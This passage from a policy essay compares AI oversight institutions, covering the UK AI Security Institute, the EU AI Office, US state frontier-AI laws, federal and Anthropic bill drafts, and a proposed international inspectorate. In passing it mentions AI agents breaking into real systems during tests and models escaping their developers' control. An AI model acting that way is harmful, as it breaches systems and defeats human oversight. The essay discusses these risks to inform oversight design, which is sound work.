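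That parent was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million a year for the four years after that, to "maintain current operations". This was a cut of 9 percent before inflation, but British spending reviews set budgets several years ahead, so the institute did not have to compete for funding every year as American agencies do.

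In October 2026 the government gave the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If spread over the three remaining years of the plan, the money would bring the institute's budget to about £100 million a year, two-thirds more than it expected. The increase followed a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly broken into real systems during tests. One of these incidents was the institute's own. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the institute had stopped the relevant work, investigated, published the results and begun to tighten its security. Like the IAEA after Iraq, the institute got more support after a failure, because the failure showed ministers that the danger was real.

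The change of governing party did the institute little harm, as one would expect from Greasley and Hanretty's study of British public bodies. This is partly because any minister who wanted to close the institute would have had to overrule advisers who had built it. Henry de Zoete, its director, advised Sunak on AI before working under a Labour government. Oliver Ilott, its founding director, left to run AI policy at DSIT, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, and now leads Burnham's AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung advised two prime ministers on AI while also serving as the institute's chief technology officer. She gave up both full-time jobs in September 2026 but became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair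 of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The institute also has a good technical reputation. Its testing team was the biggest of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). It recruits well even though it pays less than the companies do, and it advertises its "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office, to applicants in *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. That access seems real, since on 30 November Downing Street published a four-page letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent Burnham the day before.

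The institute's powerful supporters can leave office, though, and few others depend on it. Burnham moved it from one department to another with a single announcement, and a less supportive prime minister could abolish it the same way.

### Access by consent

The institute can test a private model only if the developer hands it over. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior official defended it to Politico by saying "they're American companies".

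Anthropic had already released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving it to the institute. This was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The institute regained access after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a report that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) attributed the restored access to work with the developers and the US government. Neither the institute's budget nor its standing in London could have forced the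 companies to cooperate. The institute is in a similar position to IAEA inspectors outside Iran, but it has no treaty to cite.

A statute could change this, but the government has not settled on one. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and ministers later talked of giving the institute a legal basis, but the bill never appeared. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that in October 2026 the government instead proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

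Members of Parliament have pressed for more. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has members from three parties, listed ten gaps in Britain's protection in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They include the lack of statutory powers to access models and of any power to stop a dangerous one.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposes a separate AI law. He argued in December that it could cut Britain off from the newest models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. His worry is serious, since a developer might keep a model out of a medium-sized market to avoid a compulsory inspection. But Britain lost access in September without such a law, which weakens his argument.

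The institute may find a broader base of support in the firms that check AI systems. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that this industry employs about 12,500 people in Britain and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help set the requirements these firms must meet to win government work, and the national accreditation service to certify the firms. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, the institute's free testing software, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri think could become the industry's standard.

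This plan would give the institute a group of firms that depend on its work for income. It would also be mission creep, since ministers would have to widen the institute's remit beyond security research, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching its technical staff. The firms would want standards that create plenty of work, and those are not always the ones that reduce danger most.

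The government is becoming more dependent on the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the Treasury is spending on the lab. The lab is separate from the institute, but ministers who accept help on this scale may be slower to use compulsory powers against the donors.

### What the EU AI Office can do

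The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Among other things, it regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this group. These developers must test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

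The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

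The Act gives these powers to the Commission, which exercises them through the AI Office. The Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed an independent body with its own legal personality, but the final law left the Office inside the Commission's department for digital policy. The Office therefore lacks the usual protections of an independent agency, such as a leader with a fixed term or a protected budget.

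The Office started with about €46 million, which the Commission took from existing programmes, and had about 125 staff in 2025. That is similar in size to the British institute's technical team, but only some of the Office's staff work on model safety, because the Office also has a mandate to promote European AI in industry, robotics and science. Outside help makes up for some of the shortage of safety staff. In 2025 the Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for testing models, and a panel of independent scientists can send it formal alerts about dangerous ones.

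The Office's enforcement record is short. For the first year it could not fine anyone, and it promised to cooperate with companies that signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. When xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, the Commission opened a case in January 2026 under an older law on online platforms.

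Officials also know that penalties on American companies can bring retaliation. In December 2025 the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million under the platforms law. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. The Commission has had its full powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether it will risk retaliation over an AI model.

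### Did the Office defend its rules?

The AI Act also covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or controlling medical devices. In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The Commission publicly refused, but that November it proposed a delay itself, as part of a "digital omnibus" of simplifications. In May 2026, three months before many of the duties would have begun, Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates.

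| Duties | Original date | Date after the simplification package |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and education | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Commission had practical reasons, since the bodies writing the technical standards were late and many governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the high-risk rules. But it had contributed to the problem by missing its own deadline for guidance on which uses count as high-risk.

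The rules that the AI Office enforces kept their original dates, while the rules enforced mostly by national authorities were postponed. The package also gave the Office the new job of supervising many AI products that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and AI that forms part of the largest online platforms. Wilson's idea of the "critical task" predicts this pattern. A simpler possible explanation is that the duties on general-purpose models had already taken effect and companies had a code to follow, so there was less reason to postpone them.

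It is hard to learn how firmly the Office's staff argued for the original dates, because they are Commission officials and cannot publicly oppose a Commission proposal. The Act also has an unusual weakness, because the Commission both enforces it and is usually the only institution that can propose changing or dismantling it. Such changes normally need a majority in Parliament and a large majority of member states, which protects the Act against a single hostile government.

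The delay also came when the high-risk rules had few supporters. Patashnik found that reforms last when firms have already invested in them, and most firms had not yet paid to comply. The testing companies that would certify high-risk products had earned little from the work. When politicians postpone a rule before it takes effect, they also delay the point at which it would gain defenders.

### Three American states

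New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks explaining how they manage severe risks, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The state has already opened registration for these developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the law.

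The developers will pay for the office through charges that cover its running costs. Nuclear regulation is also funded by fees, but here only a handful of companies will share the cost. If the office cost $10 million a year and eight developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1.25 million, or 0.25 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. A charge that small would not itself give them much reason to attack the office. Fee funding also means that legislators don't have to find the money each year, though they can still cap the office's spending.

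The Department of Financial Services already has examiners, lawyers and a reputation for imposing large fines, and it is funded by charges on the industries it regulates. But AI could remain a sideline in a department whose main task is supervising finance.

California's arrangement is more scattered. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for earthquakes, floods and wildfires. Developers must also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Only the attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law, for up to $1 million per violation.

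California's law exempts companies' reports from public records requests, and the state's emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. Secrecy may encourage companies to report frankly, but it also leaves the office with no visible record of success. No part of the California government has AI safety as its main job. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have set up a dedicated board for frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

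Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

| | Legal basis | Money and staff | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers' decision | £60 million a year planned to 2029–30, plus £120 million; more than 100 technical staff | None |
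| EU AI Office | AI Act and a Commission decision | About €46 million to start; about 125 staff in 2025 | Inspection, fines and withdrawal, through the Commission |
| New York office | RAISE Act | Charges on developers; opens in 2027 | Disclosure duties and fines |
| California emergency office | SB 53 | Part of an existing agency | Receives reports; the attorney general sues |
| Illinois audits | SB 315 | Private auditors, from 2028 | Compulsory annual audit |

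### Auditors who need the rule

When the law requires companies to buy an audit every year, audit firms hire specialists, develop methods and plan around the income. If a legislature later wants to repeal the requirement, these firms have a clear reason to resist, and unlike civil servants they can lobby freely. If eight developers each paid $5 million a year for audits, the auditors would earn $40 million, four times the budget of the US government's testing centre.

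American accountants show how durable such a market can be. In the 1930s Congress made independent audits compulsory for companies that sell shares to the public, and they remain compulsory. The profession survived the 2001 collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and by creating a board to inspect auditors. Congress also gave auditors more work, including a check on companies' internal controls. Opponents have since won exemptions from that check for smaller companies, but large ones still pay for it.

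Auditors have much less reason to defend the people who inspect them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. A procedural ruling in the Senate blocked the proposal. No similar effort threatened the requirement to buy an audit. An outside constituency of auditors may therefore preserve that requirement while caring little about audit quality.

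When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest, because a strict auditor can lose the client to a lenient one. The best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues. The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for one kind of air pollution, while independent measurements found that 59 percent did.

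For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment tested the changes together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Judging whether an AI model is dangerous is also far harder than measuring smoke, so an AI auditor has more room to be generous without lying.

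A state could pay for AI audits much as New York pays for its office, by charging developers. It could also choose the auditors itself and have its own staff repeat a sample of the tests. Legislators would also need to decide what the auditor checks, because a company audited only against its own safety framework can pass by promising very little in it.

The market for audits will start before the Illinois requirement does. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. That deadline depends on the president's policy and could end with it, whereas Illinois would need a new law to drop its audits. Few organisations can yet examine a frontier model competently, so a rush to hire them may give the best ones long relationships with the companies before any state has defined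 auditor independence.

### The threat from Washington

Congress could override all three state laws with one statute. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to Congress in protest, and that July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. The attorneys general had a direct interest because they enforce their states' laws, but so many others opposed the ban that their letter was probably not decisive.

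In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened in the order to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept laws his officials considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws stay in force unless a court or Congress acts.

Support for federal control extends beyond companies that want weaker rules. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress should act rather than the states, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. A state emergency office cannot judge whether a model could help an enemy build a weapon. Recent federal proposals differ on whether to override state law, and the three main bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December would leave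 stronger state laws in place.

The states' ability to resist a federal override depends partly on when it comes. California's law has been in force for less than a year, New York's office has not opened, and no auditor has yet billed a client under Illinois's law. If Congress overrides these laws in 2027, it will face a few officials and some firms hoping for business. By 2030 it could face a fee-funded regulator in New York and an audit industry with several years of contracts.

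## Proposals for a lasting AI overseer, and the case against one

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, would override the states and create the national overseer that the United States lacks. A much weaker bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, leaked in October. Some people want an international inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. The proposals differ most in who would pay the overseer and who would defend it after its founders left office. Some critics oppose any permanent AI agency.

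### Licensed auditors and a three-year limit

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would write the government's testing centre into statute, as Obernolte's narrower bill would, and also put it in charge of private auditors. The main duties would fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would have to publish a safety framework and, within a year of the law's passage, hire an auditor licensed by the centre.

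Twice a year the auditor would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough, so a company could not pass by promising very little. The draft treats a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. This gives auditors a lot of discretion, since nobody can reliably measure the risks or the benefits.

The centre could not stop a release itself. Enforcement would fall to the U.S. attorney general, who could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day and ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the audit reports and could sue too, so enforcement could continue in some states if a federal administration lost interest. But a federal suit would put the states' suits on hold, so a U.S. attorney general who wanted to protect a company could file a case and then neglect it.

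The draft authorises $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, ten times the centre's current cap. It also lets the centre charge auditors and large developers fees and spend the money without another vote in Congress. That would protect its income better than the NRC's fees do, because Congress still sets the NRC's budget every year. If eight developers split $100 million equally, each would pay $12.5 million. The largest would hardly notice, but a company with $500 million in revenue would pay 2.5 percent of it and might well complain.

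The centre, the audits, the disclosure rules and the override of state laws would all expire three years after the law passed. Each developer would go through four or five audits before then. Audit firms would hesitate to hire specialists for a market that might vanish so soon, and without that investment they would have little reason to defend the audits. The shared expiry date does give the centre an unusual ally in the developers, who would have to return to Congress in the third year to keep a single national rule. The centre's supporters could then refuse to renew the override unless the centre was renewed too. Congress could also renew the override alone, which would leave developers with neither state nor federal rules on development.

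The draft gives the centre's director 27 duties, from testing foreign models to working with the labour secretary on a list of occupations that need AI training. This would write mission creep into the founding statute, though each duty might also win the centre support from another department. The director would also have to report every year on gaps in the centre's legal powers. Niskanen would have seen this as a regular chance to ask for more powers, but Congress has few other ways to find out what the centre cannot do.

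Licensed auditors would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had checked. Without that protection, few firms might be willing to do the work. But accountants know from Arthur Andersen's collapse after Enron that a scandal can destroy a firm, while an immune auditor would have little to lose except its licence.

Few groups were quick to defend the draft. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. Americans for Responsible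 Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) called the bill an improvement that still needed critical changes.

According to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems. Like Obernolte's narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless both chambers pass it. Industry support for some kind of national rule may outlast it. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that after the November election, Chamber of Progress, a technology coalition, called on the incoming Congress to set such standards.

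### Anthropic's draft

The Anthropic bill would also require outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to check frontier models. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

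To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

Critics objected most to the limits on the Commerce Department's powers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that evaluators would certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them, and that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. The court would give the department's judgement no special weight. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the bill does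 not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim did credit the bill with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and AI systems that do AI research.

The company had a reason to want a court involved, since a judge would have given it a hearing before Commerce forced it to withdraw two models in June. The same procedure would make a justified order harder to get, especially for a department with few people who can evaluate a model.

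The bill would create an outside constituency for AI oversight but almost no bureaucratic one. Evaluators would defend the requirement because their income would depend on it. They would also compete to be cheap and undemanding, as Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned. Commerce officials would keep a register but have no rules of their own to improve or protect. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

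### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea the next month. An international inspectorate would not depend on any one president or legislature.

The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everybody. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the scale at which the Great American AI Act's duties begin. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody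 could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years, and by the third year even a single chip would be too many. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both wrong and impractical. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict a narrow field of research and check on the thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people able to do it.

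Their paper includes no funding source for the inspectors. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the treaty, and the two countries would also keep monitoring each other independently. Their mutual distrust might give each a lasting reason to fund the inspectors, but the two-party nuclear treaties that ACDA helped negotiate have all ended. The institute's researchers conceded that governments lacked the political will for the treaty and that some could misuse its monitoring for repression. They suggested starting with smaller steps to build confidence and transparency.

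The inspectors would have their own stake in prolonging the halt. It is supposed to end when researchers agree that they can align a superintelligence with human interests, and the inspectors' jobs would end or change with it. That would give them a reason to judge the evidence insufficient. The treaty's supporters might welcome a bias toward caution, but it could also keep the restrictions in place after the danger had passed.

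The IAEA's recent history is a warning for any such body. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* during the 2025 bombing of Iran. He supports an AI inspectorate and thinks chips are easier to track than uranium, because one company (TSMC in Taiwan) makes most of the advanced ones and one Dutch company (ASML) supplies the crucial machines. But the attack on Iran went ahead even though the IAEA had good access, a reputation for getting the facts right, and main findings about Iran that hardly anybody disputed.

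Some facts are also much harder for inspectors to establish. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. Brundage expects the same problem with AI, since an inspectorate could watch the ten largest data centres but would struggle to learn that a company had quietly switched off a safety feature. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a weapon, which left time to negotiate. A dangerous change to an AI system might take hours or minutes, which is too fast for any international board to meet.

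Another question is what the inspected countries get. At a hackathon, a small team coded 128 arms-control agreements for the right to inspect, the burden of reporting and the right to challenge a finding. Agreements with stronger inspection rights tended to impose heavier burdens, but the right to challenge did not increase as much. Two-party agreements had the strongest inspections, while agreements with many members had weaker inspections but offered more consultation. This was a quick exercise, and a count of clauses cannot show whom they bind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty looks mild when coded this way, though it subjects states without nuclear weapons to inspections and exempts the five recognised nuclear powers. India refused to sign the treaty because it considered it discriminatory, and built a bomb.

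A council of two would repeat that arrangement for AI, and governments with no say over the rules would have little reason to defend the inspectors. They would also gain less by staying out than India did, because they would still be exposed to an AI system that escapes control in another country.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubted in 2025 that any great power would accept a lasting AI overseer in advance of a crisis. He argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the United States needs little from other countries on AI, that verification would expose secrets the great powers guard, and that governments' views will change faster than diplomats can negotiate. He expects narrow agreements after a shock, like the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and wants experts to have short drafts ready that leaders can adopt piece by piece. Agreements written in a crisis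 are less likely to create a permanent staff.

| Proposal | Money | Legal basis | Main powers | Likely defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million a year authorised, plus fees | Statute that expires after three years | License auditors; refer violations for prosecution | Auditors, state attorneys general, firms that want one national rule |
| Anthropic's draft | No dedicated source reported | Statute | Register evaluators; ask a court to block a model | Evaluators and developers |
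| Machine Intelligence Research Institute treaty | No source named | Treaty | Ban large training runs; inspect chips; restrict research | The US and Chinese governments, while each fears the other |

### The race between learning and lobbying

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, gives the clearest argument that a government should not wait to found an agency until it knows what rules it wants. Steven Callander is a political economist at Stanford University, and in this chapter he argues in words rather than equations.

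Callander argues that people discover most of a new technology's harms only by using it. Laboratory tests help, but they reveal little about effects on society. Regulators therefore learn faster as the industry grows. Growth also gives the industry political power, which Callander attributes to the number of voters who work in its firms and supply chains, a message the public likes, money, and voters in politically important places. As a regulator gains knowledge, it therefore loses the ability to use it. His cautionary example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

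Suppose regulators will know which rule they need only once the industry earns $300 billion a year, but the industry can block any rule once it earns $200 billion. In this simple version, slowing the industry's growth does not help, because regulators would learn more slowly too and the industry would still reach $200 billion first. Regulators can pass the rule they need only if they learn earlier, for instance by testing models before release, or if they make rules harder to block.

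Callander mainly suggests delegating AI oversight to an independent agency, which an industry cannot easily overturn because the US Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to pass a law. He thinks a new AI agency would be harder to capture, and asks how finance might look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the abuses of the 2000s. A cheaper alternative is to name one existing agency in advance, so that firms cannot shop around for a friendly one. He would also try to keep the richest parts of the industry separate from those with the most jobs and public sympathy.

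If he is right, a government should create the agency before it knows what the rules should be, give it ways to learn, and let it write rules later. The Great American AI Act draft does some of this, though only for three years. Anthropic's draft would instead fix the rules early and leave Commerce unable to change them.

Callander says little about the agency's own interests. A new agency has to do some kind of work while it waits for knowledge, and its staff may become attached to that work. He also expects too much from the Senate's voting rule, which did not protect the consumer bureau in 2025. The acting director's order to stop work required no vote, and Congress cut the bureau's funding in a budget bill of a type that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

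Political power can also shift back toward regulators. In 2026, a summer of AI incidents led the British government to increase its institute's funding, even though the industry was larger than ever. A regulator that already has skilled staff can make use of such a moment, which may be a better reason to found one early than the hope of getting ahead of lobbyists.

### How developers could capture an AI regulator

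An agency that needs technical staff and allies will find most of them in the companies it oversees. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about how companies could capture regulators in the United States. They counted industry influence as capture only when the outcome served companies at the public's expense, since regulators also need the industry's knowledge.

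| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Claims that regulation would hand China the lead |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic research | 10 | University labs that depend on companies for money and computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Companies withholding details of their training data |
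| Status | 7 | Politicians who want to be close to admired executives |
| Media | 7 | Sponsored articles and events |

Most of the experts interviewed worried about weak rules, or none. Only three interviews raised industry attempts to affect competition, although the usual fear about capture is that large firms will use strict rules to shut out small ones. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with companies over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

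These counts are a rough guide. The interviewer showed each expert a list of channels, which probably prompted some answers, and the sample was neither large nor random. No one then working for a developer of general-purpose models took part. Most of the experts did not think capture had already happened, and none thought companies were trying to shape the design of regulatory bodies. Since then, a developer has drafted a bill that would set its own regulator's powers. Companies often propose legislation, and this draft became public through a leak.

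### The argument for building nothing

In *Misalignment by design*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a Washington think tank that opposes most regulation, urges Americans to keep the "governance machinery" around AI from taking root. CEI argues that no special agency is necessary because the law already punishes fraud and negligence, whether or not somebody used AI. It expects politicians to want control of the technology rather than neutral rules, and thinks the greatest danger is a government that can cheaply monitor and classify its citizens.

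The record of other agencies gives some support to the concern that an AI agency might not stay within its original purpose. The office that once licensed goods useful for weapons now investigates lumber imports. The Great American AI Act draft would give a small testing centre 27 duties before it had licensed any auditors.

The institute's alternative has its own gaps. Negligence law works after an injury, and a company that caused a catastrophe might not be able to pay for the damage. The institute concedes that the country has neglected liability rules for harmful new technologies. The institute's worry about surveillance also applies much more to police and intelligence agencies than to people who test models for dangerous abilities. And even without an AI agency, officials used export law against Anthropic's models, with fewer limits than an ordinary regulator would face.

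### Spreading expertise, and the office Congress closed

Other critics want public expertise on AI but do not want the president to control all of it. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* compares good institutions to an aeroplane that can still land after losing an engine. Laws that need a friendly administration are brittle, and Trump ended Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. The essay recommends giving state attorneys general technical help through a network based at the Federal Trade Commission. It also recommends letting whistleblowers go to court if the Labor Department has not ruled on their complaint within 180 days, a right that the draft Great American AI Act also contains. The commission now looks like a weaker home for such a network, since Trump removed one of its members in 2025 without giving a cause.

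The essay also proposes that Congress revive its former technical adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress created the office in 1972, governed by a board of senators and representatives with equal numbers from each party. The office published about 750 studies on subjects including missile defence and acid rain.

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and promised to cut the cost of Congress itself. The Office of Technology Assessment had about 140 staff and cost about $22 million a year. Some Republicans, including Amo Houghton of New York, tried to save it, but Congress cut off its funding and it closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the statute that created the office.

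The office lacked the support that keeps agencies open. It licensed nobody, and no firm or profession needed its reports to do business. Its reports had mainly served committee chairmen, but the new chairmen had not asked for any of its studies and could get technical advice free from lobbyists. The office's balance between the parties earned it a good reputation, but no one had much to lose if it closed. The testing centre is in a similar position today.

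Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced a bill in 2023 to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. This would give Congress somebody to ask whether an agency's claims were true. Legislators had no such source when Niskanen described their dealings with bureaux. Several small bodies would be harder to silence than one, because a president would have to control all of them, but each would have fewer staff and weaker allies than a single large agency. According to the essay, dispersal could also slow a later administration that wanted to act quickly and well.

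### Rules for a technology that changes

An agency founded early has to regulate the technology that exists at the time. The NRC wrote most of its rules for large water-cooled reactors, so developers of other designs had to ask for exemptions. The Great American AI Act draft defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it and modify it afterwards. The director could recommend a different definition, but only Congress could adopt one. Scher and colleagues already see signs that the amount of computing used in training may matter less, because some newer models improve by doing more computing when they answer a question. They also worry about entirely different methods that would need far fewer chips.

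Staff can make this worse, because people who have spent years counting training operations have a reason to defend the count as a measure of danger. Callander adds that the first successful companies may lobby for standards that suit their own methods, which would push later firms to copy those methods and leave other approaches unexplored, including some that might be safer.

The danger is real, but agencies can adapt. When Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit the export rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security had the authority to change the rules' technical thresholds. An agency without that authority could not adapt its rules, even with excellent staff.

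### Design remedies

Expiry dates are the usual answer to agencies that outlive their purpose. Texas has reviewed its state agencies since 1977, usually every twelve years, and an agency closes unless the legislature renews it, though most survive. A three-year limit is far shorter, and an agency that needs votes so soon may go easy on companies with allies in Congress. Congress could instead keep the agency and put the expiry date on its technical rules. The agency would then have to justify its thresholds again every few years, and its staff could drop an outdated one without losing their jobs.

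A second body could investigate accidents, as the NTSB does in aviation. Under the Great American AI Act draft, a single centre would license auditors, receive incident reports and decide whether an auditor had failed, so after a disaster it would be examining its own decisions. A separate investigator could be small, since it would need access and technical skill more than a large staff.

Mixed funding would keep an agency from depending on one payer. Annual appropriations let a hostile legislature underfund it, while fees make it dependent on a handful of companies. The draft combines the two for the centre but leaves each developer to choose and pay its own auditor. Licensing would stop the worst auditors from competing on leniency, though Duflo's experiment in Gujarat suggests that assigning auditors and paying them from a common pool would do more. Wei and colleagues similarly recommend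 finding independent funding for auditors, universities and think tanks.

The experts also proposed more technical specialists in government, earlier access to lawmaking for groups outside industry, and disclosure of lobbyists' meetings, though most doubted that disclosure would be enough. Few offered any remedy for officials who simply admire the people they regulate.

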